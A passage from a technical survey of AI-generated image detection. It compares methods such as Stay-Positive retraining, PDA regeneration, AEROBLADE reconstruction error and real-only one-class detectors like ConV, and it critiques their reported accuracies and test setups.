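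The benefit of retraining is less clear on VQDM, a latent diffusion model in GenImage. The Corvi detector's accuracy rose from 80.9% to 99.0% at the usual threshold of 0.5, but its AP was already 98.7% before retraining. A better threshold might have given much of that improvement without retraining.

Sundara Rajan and Lee then added compressed, resized and recoloured versions of the generated images. The retrained Corvi detector's AP on FLUX was 94.2% in this test, against 74.6% for the original. The aligned detector gained less, from 87.8% to 91.9%, and lost 0.2 points on Stable Diffusion.

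The original Corvi detector did better on FLUX here than in the first test (74.6% against 57.3%), and the researchers infer that processing removes artifacts that had misled it. The gain may instead come from a change in the mix of images. If the unprocessed fakes stayed in the test set, the share of generated images rose from a third to a half. That alone would double the ratio of correct detections to false alarms at any threshold, raising a precision of 57.3% to 72.8%.

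### Partly generated photographs

If real features can cancel fake ones, a photograph with a small generated region should be especially hard for an ordinary detector. Sundara Rajan and Lee tested this on images that Conde and colleagues had made for *Recursive InPainting (RIP)* (2024). In inpainting, a model fills in a masked part of an image. Recursive inpainting repeats this on the result, masking a different part each round, so the total number of repainted pixels, counted over all rounds, can exceed 100% of the image. Each group had 300 inpainted images to rank against the 6,000 real ones, so a random ranking would get an AP of about 5%.

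| Detector | 50% repainted | 150% repainted |
|---|---|---|
| Corvi: original | 6.1% | 98.1% |
| Corvi: retrained | 97.5% | 99.98% |
| Aligned: original | 49.7% | 100% |
| Aligned: retrained | 99.7% | 100% |

Sundara Rajan and Lee's explanation is that an image at the 50% level is still mostly real, and that in the original detectors its real features outweigh the traces of generation. The table fits this explanation well.

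But it may be wrong to call the rest of such an image real. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, point out that inpainting with a latent diffusion model normally sends the whole photograph through the autoencoder, so the decoder leaves its traces even where nobody edited anything. They ran the original Corvi detector on several versions of the same photographs:

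| Version | Share labelled generated |
|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | 1% |
| Photograph passed through the autoencoder, nothing repainted | 91% |
| Ordinary inpainting | 89% |
| Inpainting, with the original pixels restored outside the mask | 11% |

The last two versions contain exactly the same generated content, so the detector was responding almost entirely to the decoder's traces in the background. Some common editing tools offer an option to restore the background this way.

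Nebioglu and colleagues did not test the retrained version. If the recursive images had also gone through the autoencoder whole, the retrained detectors' success shows that they pick up a faint trace spread over the entire picture. That is useful, but it isn't the same as finding a small fake region in a real photograph. Running them on images with restored backgrounds would show whether they can do that too. The two papers also report different results for the original Corvi detector. In one, it did little better than chance on half-repainted images, while in the other it caught 89% of inpainted images, even though the typical mask covered only about 4% of the picture. The papers used different images and inpainting models, and neither explains the gap.

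### Paintings and video games

A detector that takes the absence of traces to mean "real" ought to cope with real images of any kind, including kinds it has never seen. To check, Sundara Rajan and Lee compared the scores of their 6,000 real test images with those of five other groups:

- 8,000 ImageNet photographs
- 6,382 landscape frames from the Grand Theft Auto (GTA) video games
- 2,235 Cubist paintings
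- 1,483 Pop Art works
- 4,334 works of modern art

Both retrained detectors gave all of these groups similarly low probabilities of being generated. Game frames and Cubist paintings have very little in common with the photographs in COCO and LSUN, so this result is decent support for the idea that real images need only share a lack of decoder traces. The support would be stronger if the original detectors were plotted too, because many ordinary detectors also classify unfamiliar images as real. Without them, the comparison doesn't show that retraining made any difference here.

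The same test went less well for GANs. Sundara Rajan and Lee trained a ResNet-50 on the ProGAN images and LSUN photographs behind CNNSpot, then retrained its last layer. Accuracy improved on some test sets, from 93.3% to 99.0% on StyleGAN2 and from 54.3% to 75.6% on photographs that a network had enlarged. It fell from about 99.9% to 86.75% on two others, CRN and IMLE. The real images in both sets are frames from the video game GTA, and the retrained detector gave these frames higher scores than other real images. Some of the patterns it had learned from ProGAN evidently also occur in video games.

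The AP on both sets stayed at 99.99%, so the detector still ranked nearly every generated image above nearly every game frame. The loss in accuracy must come from game frames that scored above the threshold. If each set is half real, the detector wrongly flagged about 26% of the game frames. As with the enlarged street sign in the example, something in the frames had been keeping their scores low, and retraining removed that effect. A higher threshold would fix the problem on these two sets, but choosing it would require knowing in advance that the detector would be given game frames.

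### Why the constraint has to wait

Sundara Rajan and Lee found that a simpler approach, forbidding negative weights from the start and training the whole network once, hurt accuracy on real images. They suspect that the network learns to treat the absence of a real feature as a fake feature.

The trick takes one extra step inside the network. Suppose a neuron's output u is 1 for images with WEBP artifacts and 0 for the others. A neuron in the next layer can compute

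v = ReLU(1 − u)

which is 1 exactly when WEBP artifacts are missing. Give v a positive weight and the last layer obeys the constraint while still using WEBP as a sign of realness. This would also explain why real images suffer. A COCO photograph has no WEBP artifacts either, so v counts against it just as it does against a fake.

More generally, a ban on negative weights restricts very little when the network is free to choose its features, because it can turn almost any feature upside down. The ban works only on features that already exist. In the first, unconstrained stage the network can simply put a negative weight on u, and so has less reason to build v. (This last step is an inference, but it fits their decision to freeze the features.)

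Sundara Rajan and Lee accept that some reversed features probably survive. A neuron might combine the two kinds of evidence, for instance as ReLU(a − u), where a measures the decoder's traces and u measures WEBP compression. An image with a = 2 then scores 2 without compression (u = 0) and only 1 with it (u = 1). Their evidence is indirect, because it comes from comparing detectors' performance on WEBP-compressed fakes. The retrained aligned detector still does worse on these than a detector that never saw LSUN, so something about WEBP must remain in the features. Cleaning the training data worked better than retraining, but it requires knowing what to clean.

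So the method still depends on a sample of real images, first to decide which features exist and then to set their weights. If the sample is unrepresentative, the detector can also learn false signs of generation, which the constraint does not remove. When Sundara Rajan and Lee enlarged 500 photographs, the retrained Corvi detector gave them higher probabilities of being fake, as the original detector had.

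### How far a family extends

The absence of a generator family's traces shows only that no member of that family made the image. Sundara Rajan and Lee acknowledge this and limit their claims to known families. Calling the image real would be wrong if a generator outside the family made it.

A family of decoders may also be narrower than its name suggests. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) measured how much an image changes when it passes through an autoencoder. A small change suggests that the image has been through one before. With the exact decoder of each of four Stable Diffusion versions, this method caught 94–100% of that version's images at a 5% false-alarm rate. With near-identical versions of the same decoders, it caught only 7–42%. Trained detectors are evidently more tolerant of such differences, since the Corvi detector was trained on LDM images and, once retrained, ranked FLUX images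 almost perfectly. But Pandey also trained detectors on photographs and their autoencoder copies, much as the aligned detector does, and a mild blur or a single resize with a JPEG re-save cut their detection rates by 19 to 27 points. A detector that calls an image real unless it finds traces of generation will miss generated images whose traces have been removed by processing.

Later tests of the aligned detector used the original version, so they measure its weaknesses but don't show whether retraining with Stay-Positive fixes them. In *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), the original version scored 21% on one set of FLUX images and averaged 61% over five newer generators. The retrained version's AP of 90.5% on FLUX suggests that it would do better, but AP doesn't indicate where the threshold would fall.

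The presumption can also fail for real photographs. Von Stryk and Keuper (2026) note in *LAION-Mobile* that recent smartphones use neural networks to remove noise and merge exposures, so an ordinary photograph may carry traces much like a generator's even before anyone edits it.

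## Regenerating an image to see whether it was real

A detector that looks only for known traces can't distinguish a photograph from the output of an unfamiliar generator, because neither has those traces. In *PDA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to separate the two by passing the image through a known generator and examining the output. They argue that a photograph picks up the known generator's traces and then resembles its other images, whereas an image from an unfamiliar generator keeps some of its original traces and remains distinguishable from them.

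Post-hoc distribution alignment (PDA) still uses known fakes as the in-distribution class, but it counts an image outside that class as real only if a regenerated version of the image falls inside it.

### The decision procedure

Wang and colleagues train a ResNet-50 to separate images made by the known generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, from photographs, and take features from the network's second-to-last layer. PDA therefore learns its features from both classes but applies a one-class rule to them. Unfamiliar inputs often produce a few extreme activations, so the method caps each image's activations at their 90th percentile. It then reduces the features to two dimensions with t-SNE and uses the points for 3,000 Stable Diffusion images as the reference set.

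Let d(x) be the distance from image x to its 20th-nearest neighbour in the reference set. Using only the nearest neighbour worked badly, because a single stray reference point can make an unfamiliar image look familiar. To set the threshold τ, Wang and colleagues regenerate 3,000 other photographs and choose the value that 95% of their distances fall below. PDA then handles a new image x, whose regenerated version is G(x), as follows:

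1. If d(x) ≤ τ, it labels x generated.
2. Otherwise it regenerates x, and if d(G(x)) ≤ τ, it labels x real.
3. If d(G(x)) > τ, it labels x generated, by an unknown generator.

Here are three images with made-up distances and τ = 1:

| Image | d(x) | d(G(x)) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 6 | 0.7 | Real |
| Stable Diffusion image | 0.5 | not needed | Generated |
| Image from an unknown generator | 5 | 3 | Generated |

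The photograph starts far from the Stable Diffusion images, and regeneration moves it among them. The Stable Diffusion image is already among them, so PDA stops at the first step. Regeneration brings the unknown generator's image closer but leaves it outside that group.

The last row needs evidence. Stable Diffusion should leave its traces in every image it regenerates, including those from other generators, so it isn't obvious why those images should stay apart from the reference set. Wang and colleagues plotted the distances and found that regenerated photographs moved close to the reference set, while regenerated images from GLIDE, VQDM and ADM (a diffusion model that works directly on pixels) mostly stayed further away. Average frequency spectra showed the same pattern.

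Regeneration can't add information about where an image came from, since G(x) is computed from x. At best, it moves photographs into a region the network models well, where leftover traces of another generator are easier to detect. If the network can't distinguish a new generator's images from photographs either before or after regeneration, PDA will classify them as real.

### How accurate it is

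The first version of the paper, from February 2025, tested six generators from GenImage, with 3,000 images from each and 3,000 photographs. The plain classifier in this table is a ResNet-50 trained on photographs and Stable Diffusion images. ZeroFake needs no training and checks how an image changes when a diffusion model reconstructs it using a misleading prompt.

| Test generator | Plain classifier | ZeroFake | PDA |
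|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (known) | 98.5% | 85.6% | 96.0% |
| Wukong | 94.7% | 78.4% | 92.1% |
| GLIDE | 64.3% | 85.0% | 98.1% |
| VQDM | 59.0% | 69.4% | 97.9% |
| ADM | 54.7% | 83.0% | 98.1% |
| BigGAN | 63.4% | 82.6% | 98.2% |
| Average | 72.4% | 80.7% | 96.7% |

The latest version reports an average accuracy of 96.69% on 16 test sets, 15 of them from sources other than the known generator. That is almost the same as the 96.73% in the first version, and the figures for the original six sets haven't changed. The additions include Midjourney, DALL·E 2, SDXL and several older GANs. One of the 16 sets is a collection of faces mostly from StyleGAN, which is also listed separately. SDXL dates from 2023, so these tests don't show how well PDA works on current generators.

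The plain classifier beats PDA on Stable Diffusion and on Wukong, a Chinese text-to-image model that resembles it. This may be because, when a Stable Diffusion image narrowly misses the threshold, PDA regenerates it, which makes it look even more like a Stable Diffusion image, and then labels it real. This isn't a risk with images from a very different generator. If Wang and colleagues used the same photographs in every comparison, the gap between PDA's results on BigGAN and Wukong implies that it missed at least 12% of Wukong's images.

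Some of the accuracies are higher than the procedure should allow. The threshold leaves out about 5% of regenerated photographs, and PDA labels those photographs as generated. With equal numbers of real and generated images, accuracy should therefore be at most about 97.5%, but four of the six accuracies are higher. When Wang and colleagues lowered the threshold to the 91st percentile, the maximum should have fallen to 95.5%, but accuracy on the same four generators stayed at 97.8% or above.

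t-SNE may be responsible. It arranges a given set of points on a map and has no fixed rule for placing a new one. PDA presumably has to redraw the map to include the test images, which changes the distances and could make one image's label depend on the others in the batch. Wang and colleagues also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which can apply one fixed projection to every image. PDA then averaged 95.7%, and no generator exceeded 96.8%. Those figures are easier to believe, and they are still far above the plain classifier's.

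The comparison with the plain classifier is also weak, because that classifier's low accuracy on unfamiliar generators may partly reflect a badly placed threshold. Yang and colleagues showed that such a threshold can make accuracy low even when a classifier ranks images well. The column that Wang and colleagues label AP can't settle this, because it is only the mean of the accuracies.

### Changing the generator, the photographs and the processing

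When Wang and colleagues regenerated images with Kandinsky 2.2 instead of Stable Diffusion, average accuracy fell only to 95.7%. Both are latent diffusion models, so it is unclear whether a GAN or a pixel-based diffusion model would also work. The feature network matters more than the choice between these two models. PDA averaged 81.6% with 20,000 generated training images and 94.2% with 60,000.

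PDA also worked on photographs from four collections, with accuracies from 95.8% on LSUN's scenes to 98.6% on celebrity faces. This is encouraging for the generated-ID framing. The detector doesn't need a sample that covers every kind of photograph, as long as regeneration leaves much the same traces on all of them.

PDA's accuracy on compressed images looks suspiciously high. It averaged 96.7% after JPEG compression at quality 50 and 97.2% at quality 70, compared with 96.7% on unprocessed images. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) explain how GenImage can produce such results. Its photographs are already JPEG files and its generated images are lossless PNG files, so compression at first damages the photographs less. Zhou and Wang tested a different detection score, whose AUROC rose from 0.740 to 0.762 after compression. When they saved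 every image as a JPEG before running the test, the rise halved, and the rest came almost entirely from BigGAN. PDA's compression results need the same correction before they count as evidence of robustness.

Image size could also be helping PDA. In GenImage, BigGAN's images are 128 pixels wide and Stable Diffusion's are 512. A small image that has been enlarged may still look soft after regeneration, and that softness could explain its distance from the reference set. Repeating the test with all images in one size and format would show how much of PDA's advantage comes from generation traces.

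### How far an image moves

PDA looks at where an image lands after regeneration. A simpler test looks at how far it moved. Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, introduced this version for latent diffusion models. They pass an image x through the encoder E and decoder D of a model's autoencoder and measure the reconstruction error

Δ(x) = dist(x, D(E(x)))

where the distance is LPIPS, which compares two images by the responses they produce in a pretrained network. A small error means that the image is probably generated. The generator could have used any of several autoencoders, so AEROBLADE tries a few and keeps the smallest error.

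Every image from a latent diffusion model comes out of its decoder, so encoding and decoding it again hardly changes it. An image that the decoder can't produce changes more, because the process replaces it with a nearby one that the decoder can produce. The size of this change, Δ(x), is therefore an anomaly score with generated images as the in-distribution class. FLIPAD applies the same idea by inverting a generator's last layer. AEROBLADE needs no training images because the autoencoder defines the class.

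Ricker and colleagues tested 1,000 images per generator against 1,000 photographs, so a random ranking would get an average precision of about 0.5.

| Autoencoder | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Kandinsky 2.1 | Midjourney 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 0.991 | 0.777 | 0.878 | 0.924 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.722 | 0.996 | 0.879 | 0.997 |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 0.552 | 0.623 | 0.999 | 0.858 |
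| Smallest error of the three | 0.978 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.996 |

Detection is almost perfect with the matching autoencoder but can be close to useless with a mismatched one. Midjourney's autoencoder isn't public, but Stable Diffusion 2's worked well in its place. Adding many denoising steps to the reconstruction made detection worse.

The test can even give the opposite of the correct result for images from an unrelated generator. *Semantic-Aware Reconstruction Error for Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2025) reports that when images were reconstructed with the whole of Stable Diffusion 1, those from ADM and BigGAN changed more than photographs did. A membership test would label these generated images real with great confidence, which is the error PDA's extra step is meant to prevent.

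### AEROBLADE on newer images

In November 2026, Pandey retested AEROBLADE with thresholds set to wrongly flag 5% of real images. A random score would catch 5% of generated images at those thresholds. AEROBLADE caught 56.8% on GenImage, 5.2% on Chameleon, and 8.9% on Synthbuster, a benchmark whose nine generators include SDXL, DALL·E 3 and Adobe's Firefly.

The age of the autoencoders can't fully explain this, because AEROBLADE caught only 7–8.5% of Synthbuster's images from Stable Diffusion 1.3, 1.4 and 2, whose autoencoders it had. Pandey's own score, which measures the change in the features of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network, caught nearly all of these images with the matching autoencoders. So the images contained traces that AEROBLADE's way of measuring the change missed. Pandey gave AEROBLADE only a central crop of at most 256 pixels, which may have contributed to the misses.

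The reconstruction error also depends on what is in the picture. Ricker and colleagues found that plain areas are easier to reconstruct than detailed ones, especially in photographs. A blurred photograph has little detail, so it can look generated. In Pandey's GenImage test, AEROBLADE flagged 48% of the slightly blurred photographs as generated.

The same effect can produce good results for the wrong reason. Zhou and Wang used an AEROBLADE-style score on BigGAN, which has no autoencoder, and got an AUROC of 0.911 when they resized every image to 512 pixels, but only 0.528 at the original size. The score probably reflected the smoothness of the enlarged images. On Midjourney, resizing lowered the AUROC from 0.989 to 0.834.

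Better autoencoders reproduce nearly every image well, which makes the error from a single pass less informative. *AEDR* avoids this problem by passing the image through the autoencoder twice and dividing the first error by the second, t = L₁ / L₂. A member of the class changes by about the same amount each time, so t is close to 1. An outsider moves into the class on the first pass and changes less on the second, so t is larger. Suppose a detailed member has errors of 6 and 6, and a plain outsider has errors of 4 and 1. The outsider looks like the better fit if only the first error is used, but the ratio is 1 for the member and 4 for the outsider.

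With FLUX as the known generator, LatentTracer, which relies on a single reconstruction error, wrongly attributed 81–95% of the images from seven other generators to FLUX. AEDR did so for 0.2–23%, with the highest rate on SDXL images. All the images from outside FLUX were also generated, so these results are more about attribution than about telling FLUX's images from photographs.

### Photographs that have already been through an autoencoder

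Both tests assume that a photograph hasn't been through the generator before. But many inpainting tools send the whole picture through an autoencoder. A photograph edited with one of these tools is still real by Xu and colleagues' definition, which allows light processing of this kind. Another pass through the same autoencoder will hardly change it, however, so AEROBLADE will classify it as generated.

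PDA has the same problem by design. It sets its threshold so that 95% of regenerated photographs count as generated. If a user has already regenerated a photograph the same way, PDA's first step should therefore label it generated about 95% of the time. PDA makes this mistake more reliably when its main assumption holds well.

Detectors trained on autoencoder copies behave this way too. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) tests detectors on copies of photographs made by three autoencoders. DDA, which was trained on such copies, flagged 94.9% of those from SDXL's autoencoder, 99.7% from Stable Diffusion 2's and 68.2% from Stable Diffusion 3.5's. A linear classifier on DINOv3 features flagged 3.0%, 7.9% and 0.4%. The paper treats these low rates as a blind spot, but if the copies still count as real, the linear classifier got them right. Its accuracy on GenImage was 96.5%, so it wasn't simply calling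 everything real.

Pandey ran a similar check on 1,000 photographs, passing each one once through Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder. A detector trained on autoencoder copies then flagged 97.6% of them, while detectors trained on generated images flagged 15–25%. Before the pass, the rates were 4–5%.

Processing can also push generated images out of the class. With the same made-up scale as before (τ = 1), PDA would go wrong on all of these:

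| Image | d(x) | d(G(x)) | PDA's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph already regenerated by Stable Diffusion | 0.7 | not needed | Generated |
| Stable Diffusion image, resized and compressed | 1.3 | 0.6 | Real |
| Image from an unknown generator whose traces don't survive regeneration | 5 | 0.8 | Real |

AEROBLADE would probably make the same three errors, since the first image would barely change when regenerated and the other two could change as much as a photograph does. Adding more autoencoders helps only if one of them matches the generator's and the image still has its traces. Pandey tried several autoencoders on Chameleon's web images, and the best one detected 37% of the generated images.

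## Detectors trained only on real images

AEROBLADE needs an autoencoder similar to the one used to generate the image, and PDA needs a known generator to compare against. A detector that models photographs needs neither, so in principle it can detect images from generators that don't exist yet.

Li, Li and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt at this in *Detection of Deep Network Generated Images Using Disparities in Color Components*. A generator computes red, green and blue values with no explicit rule tying them together, so they expected the relations between colours to differ from those in photographs. They filtered out each image's coarse content and summarised the colour patterns in the remaining detail with 588 numbers. They trained a standard one-class support vector machine (SVM) on 10,000 celebrity faces, setting it to place about 5% of real faces outside the class.

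On 128×128-pixel faces, the SVM detected at least 96% of images from each of three generators and accepted 94% of real faces from a second collection. At 64×64 pixels, it detected almost every image from DCGAN and from a variational autoencoder, but only 32% of those from WGAN-GP. An ordinary two-class classifier, using the same 588 numbers but more training images, reached 99.9% accuracy on the same WGAN-GP task. The numbers therefore contained enough information to detect WGAN-GP images, but the one-class SVM could not learn which of them mattered because it trained only on real images.

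### Making photographs resemble one another

Bi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Generated Images by Real Images Only*, looked for features that would place photographs close together. They count only pictures from digital cameras as real, which leaves out the paintings and video game frames that Sundara Rajan and Lee included. Their detector turns an image into features in four steps:

1. A denoising network estimates a clean version of the image, and the detector subtracts it. This leaves mostly noise, with little of the subject.
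2. A Fourier transform measures how strongly each horizontal and vertical frequency occurs in that noise.
3. The detector sets the weak frequencies to zero and squares the rest, so that peaks stand out.
4. It keeps every 32nd frequency in each direction. For an image of 256×256 pixels, this gives an 8×8 grid, or 64 numbers.

A one-class SVM then compares these numbers with those of the training photographs tᵢ. It accepts an image x as real if

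Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−‖x − tᵢ‖² / 2σ²) ≥ ρ

where training sets the weights αᵢ and the threshold ρ. A training photograph at distance σ from x contributes 61% of its weight, and one at distance 4σ contributes 0.03%. The SVM therefore accepts places that have enough training photographs nearby. Unlike Deep SVDD's sphere, the accepted region can have any shape and can even consist of separate pieces.

A generator enlarges small arrays of numbers into a full image, which leaves a faint grid in the noise and regularly spaced peaks in the frequency spectrum. Bi and colleagues found peaks spaced at a quarter or an eighth of the image size for the six generators they examined. In a 256-pixel image, the peaks fall at every 64th or every 32nd frequency, which are exactly the frequencies that the detector keeps. Photographs end up close together because they have little energy at those frequencies, except near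 the centre of the spectrum.

The phrase "real images only" is a little misleading because, although the SVM was trained without generated images, knowledge of generators shaped the features it received. Bi and colleagues chose an interval of 32 because it gave the best accuracy on test sets that included generated images, 92.6% compared with 79.1% for an interval of 4. Accuracy also depended heavily on the denoising network, averaging 85% over ten generators with the best of three networks and 72% with the worst.

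The same features make the detector less reliable on heavily compressed images. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8×8 pixels, which also produces peaks at every 32nd frequency of a 256-pixel image. Bi and colleagues report that strong compression leaves bright spots like those of generated images and lowers the detector's performance. A heavily compressed photograph can therefore fall outside the region of real images.

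### How many photographs the region needs

To find out how much data the method needs, Bi and colleagues trained it on random samples of 100 to 1,000 photographs, repeating each size 100 times. Accuracy was above 80% with 100 photographs and peaked with 800. The final detector, trained on 800 photographs, averaged 85% over the ten generators. Their earlier two-class detector averaged 88%, but they had trained it on 720,000 images.

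They also cite a theoretical limit on how often a new photograph falls outside the region. The limit shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the sample size. But it assumes that new photographs come from the same source as the sample, and it doesn't limit how many generated images fall inside.

The source of the photographs mattered a lot. Bi and colleagues trained the SVM on 800 photographs from each of six test sets in turn. Each set pairs one generator's images with a collection of real ones. HiSD, one of the generators, is based on an autoencoder.

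| Source of the training photographs | Accuracy on the StyleGAN2 set | Accuracy on the HiSD set | Average over six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 set | 96.2% | 66.0% | 85.5% |
| HiSD set | 64.6% | 90.2% | 76.9% |
| CycleGAN set | 84.4% | 79.2% | 88.2% |

A detector trained on one collection can lose about 30 points on another. The CycleGAN set, whose photographs cover more kinds of subjects, gave the best average. So whether 800 photographs are enough depends on which ones are used. The choice of features matters at least as much, since a one-class SVM fails on the features that current encoders provide.

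### The same test with generated images inside

Bi and colleagues also reversed the experiment by building the region from generated images alone. The region was not dense enough, training did not converge, and accuracy was close to chance. They conclude that generated images differ too much from one another to form a dense region. If that holds in general, the basic assumption behind treating generated images as the in-distribution class is wrong. Zeng and colleagues found the opposite for text, where modeling the machine-written class worked much better than modeling the human-written one.

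Bi and colleagues describe the test in only one sentence and one plot, and they don't say which generators they used. There are also several reasons not to generalise from it.

The choice of features matters most. Images that form distant groups on one feature can form a single group on another, as in the earlier example of generators at −10 and 10. Here, adding up the heights of the peaks instead of recording their positions might bring the generators together. Bi and colleagues had selected features in which photographs look alike, so it isn't surprising that generated images didn't look alike in them.

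The failure to converge is also hard to interpret. Training a one-class SVM is a convex problem that always has a solution, and the resulting region can surround several separate groups. A solver may still fail to converge if the squared amplitudes vary enormously, or "converge" may mean that accuracy never settled as the sample grew. Neither would be much evidence about whether generated images are compact.

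Accuracy near 50% also doesn't show what went wrong, because a region gives that result whether it contains every test image or none of them. In the first case, generated images would be scattered widely enough to surround the photographs. In the second, the region would fit its training images too tightly, and a wider kernel might fix it. An AUROC would have helped distinguish the two cases.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that each generator's images do cluster. Bi and colleagues trained a classifier on the enhanced noise spectra to tell apart photographs and images from several generators, and its AUROC was above 97%. The reversed test is therefore decent evidence that images from different generators don't form a single cluster in this kind of spectrum. It doesn't test features trained to capture what generators share.

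Three of the same researchers later got a very different result with CLIP's features. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Arbitrary Data Sources for AI-Generated Image Detection Without Sacrificing Generalization*, trained a small autoencoder to reproduce the CLIP features of a single class. For a new image with features f(x), they compute the deviation

A(x) = |f(x) − D(E(f(x)))|

separately for each feature, where E and D are the autoencoder's two halves. Images of the class that the autoencoder learned should have small deviations. This table compares photographs with generated images as that class, averaged over test sets from 15 generators:

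| Training set | Autoencoder fitted to photographs | Autoencoder fitted to generated images |
|---|---|---|
| ProGAN and photographs | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and photographs | 93.0% | 92.7% |

Here it makes almost no difference whether real or generated images serve as the reference. The detector trains a final classifier on the deviations of both classes instead of applying a one-class rule, so it can exploit any pattern that separates them, whichever class deviates less. The result shows that one generator's images are regular enough to be a useful reference in CLIP's features, but not that a closed boundary around them would work on its own.

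### Looking for images that change too much

In *Detecting Generated Images by Fitting Natural Image Distributions*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025) rely on DINOv2 instead of collecting a sample of photographs. DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, learned its features from a large set of unlabeled images. The paper's detector, ConV (short for consistency verification), alters an image slightly and measures how much its DINOv2 features change.

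The reasoning behind it is geometric. Each possible image is a point in space, and all photographs form a curved surface within that space. Flipping a photograph or slightly changing its colours gives another plausible photograph, so these changes move the point along the surface. A generated image x_g lies slightly off the surface. If x_M is the nearest point on the surface, the step from x_M to x_g, p = x_g − x_M, is perpendicular to the surface.

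Zhang and colleagues want two functions, f₁ and f₂, that agree on every photograph but react differently to a step off the surface. For a small step,

f₁(x_g) − f₂(x_g) ≈ (∇f₁ − ∇f₂) · p

where the gradients ∇f₁ and ∇f₂, taken at x_M, point in the direction in which each function grows fastest. If ∇f₁ is perpendicular to the surface and ∇f₂ runs along it, then ∇f₂ · p is zero. The difference is then ∇f₁ · p, which is almost never zero.

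In two dimensions, the surface might be the horizontal axis, with generated images at some height y above or below it. The functions f₁ = y and f₂ = 0 meet the conditions. They agree on the axis and differ by y everywhere else.

For f₁, Zhang and colleagues propose the training loss of a model like DINOv2, which should barely change along the surface. For f₂, they use the same loss after a transformation h, so f₂(x) = f₁(h(x)). The working detector replaces the loss with a simpler score,

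s(x) = cos(φ(x), φ(h(x)))

where φ gives the DINOv2 features. The transformation combines a flip, small colour changes and a blur, and the detector averages the score over 20 random versions. A low average means that the image is probably generated.

The argument fails at f₂. In the two-dimensional example, f₂ can be zero everywhere only if the transformation brings every point back to the axis. A flip doesn't do this, because it turns a generated image into a mirrored generated image that is just as far from the surface. If the model treats mirror images alike, f₁ and f₂ will agree on generated images as well as on photographs. A small colour change doesn't remove the step p either. Blur comes closer, because it weakens the fine detail that often contains traces of generation. Leaving out blur lowered AUROC more than leaving out either of the other changes, but only from 87.1% to 85.5%.

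A simpler explanation is that DINOv2 learned to keep its features stable on the images it trained on, and that this stability carries over less well to unfamiliar images. If so, the method's success should depend on the particular model, and the experimental results are consistent with this. AUROC was between 68% and 75% with four other encoders, including CLIP, and 63% with the smallest version of DINOv2. The geometric argument gives no reason to expect such large differences. The method also fails on very realistic generated images. Zhang and colleagues found that the transformations barely change the features of these images.

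### Adding a flow, and generated images

As generators improve, their images should move closer to the surface, so Zhang and colleagues built a second version, F-ConV, to push them away again. It adds a normalizing flow, an invertible network g that turns a feature vector v into another vector z = g(v). Training makes the vectors of photographs follow a standard normal distribution, which is far simpler than their original one. Because g is invertible, the likelihood of any image's features has an exact formula:

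log p(v) = log p_Z(g(v)) + log |det(∂g/∂v)|

The first term is the log of the normal density at z. The second term corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes space around v. For example, if v is a single number and g(v) = 2v, the density at v is twice the normal density at 2v.

ConV is a real-only detector, but F-ConV is not, because it also trains on generated images. F-ConV's loss raises the likelihood of photographs and lowers that of generated images, and it does the same with the similarity of features before and after the transformation. A flow trained only on photographs would be a real-ID detector, with low likelihood as its anomaly score. Without the likelihood part of the loss, F-ConV's AUROC on the ImageNet benchmark dropped from 93.8% to 89.2%, so much of its advantage over ConV comes from lowering the likelihood of known generated images.

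These are the AUROCs on each benchmark, with two earlier detectors for comparison. Zhang and colleagues trained F-ConV on ProGAN images for the first two rows.

| Test images | AEROBLADE | UnivFD | ConV | F-ConV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, nine generators | 57.9% | 85.4% | 87.1% | 93.8% |
| LSUN bedrooms, seven generators | 53.9% | 79.5% | 87.3% | 92.0% |
| Frames from Sora | 57.1% | 77.1% | 87.7% | 91.7% |
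| Frames from Open-Sora | 55.8% | 67.1% | 82.8% | 90.2% |
| FLUX.1 | not tested | not tested | 87.4% | 90.2% |

ConV beats UnivFD in all four comparisons without training on any generated images. It also matches the 87.8% that Zhang and colleagues got, apparently on the FLUX images, with a linear classifier trained on DINOv2 features of real and generated images. ConV scores below its averages on some generators, including 75.3% on DiT, a diffusion model in the ImageNet test, and 73.7% on ADM's bedroom images.

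The video results are less certain than the others. Sora is OpenAI's video generator, and Open-Sora is an open-source counterpart. Zhang and colleagues compared frames from both with photographs from LAION, a collection of web images. Video frames have their own compression and motion blur, so a detector could partly be separating video from photographs. Frames from real videos would have been a fairer comparison. The 5,000 Open-Sora frames also come from only 100 videos, and frames from the same video look similar.

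On GenImage, Zhang and colleagues report only accuracy, which is 80.1% for ConV and 90.1% for F-ConV. They chose each threshold to separate the test classes as well as possible, so accuracy in practice would probably be lower.

Several newer detectors also avoid training on generated images. *Training-free Detection of AI-generated images via Cropping Robustness* (2025) introduces WaRPAD, which measures how much an image's features respond to changes in its finest detail. *DRIFT* (2026) trains a one-class detector on three collections of photographs and tests it on images that include 1,000 from Gemini and ChatGPT. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SaySee, which uses pairs of text descriptions to find a direction in a model's features that corresponds to "AI-generated", then uses photographs to correct for format, image type and content.

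### Turning scores into p-values

ConV ranks images but gives no principled way to choose a threshold. *RealStats* (Zisman and Shaham, 2026) uses a reference set of real images to choose one. It calculates how unusual each test image would be if it were real.

They begin with statistics much like ConV's score. They add faint random noise to an image and measure how similar its features remain. With six encoders and two noise strengths, this gives 12 statistics. For a statistic s, let F̂(t) be the share of reference images whose value is at most t. The p-value of a new image is

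p(x) = 2 · min( F̂(s(x)), 1 − F̂(s(x)) )

If 20 of 1,000 reference images have a value at or below the new image's, then F̂ is 0.02 and p is 0.04. p is also 0.04 if 20 have a higher value.

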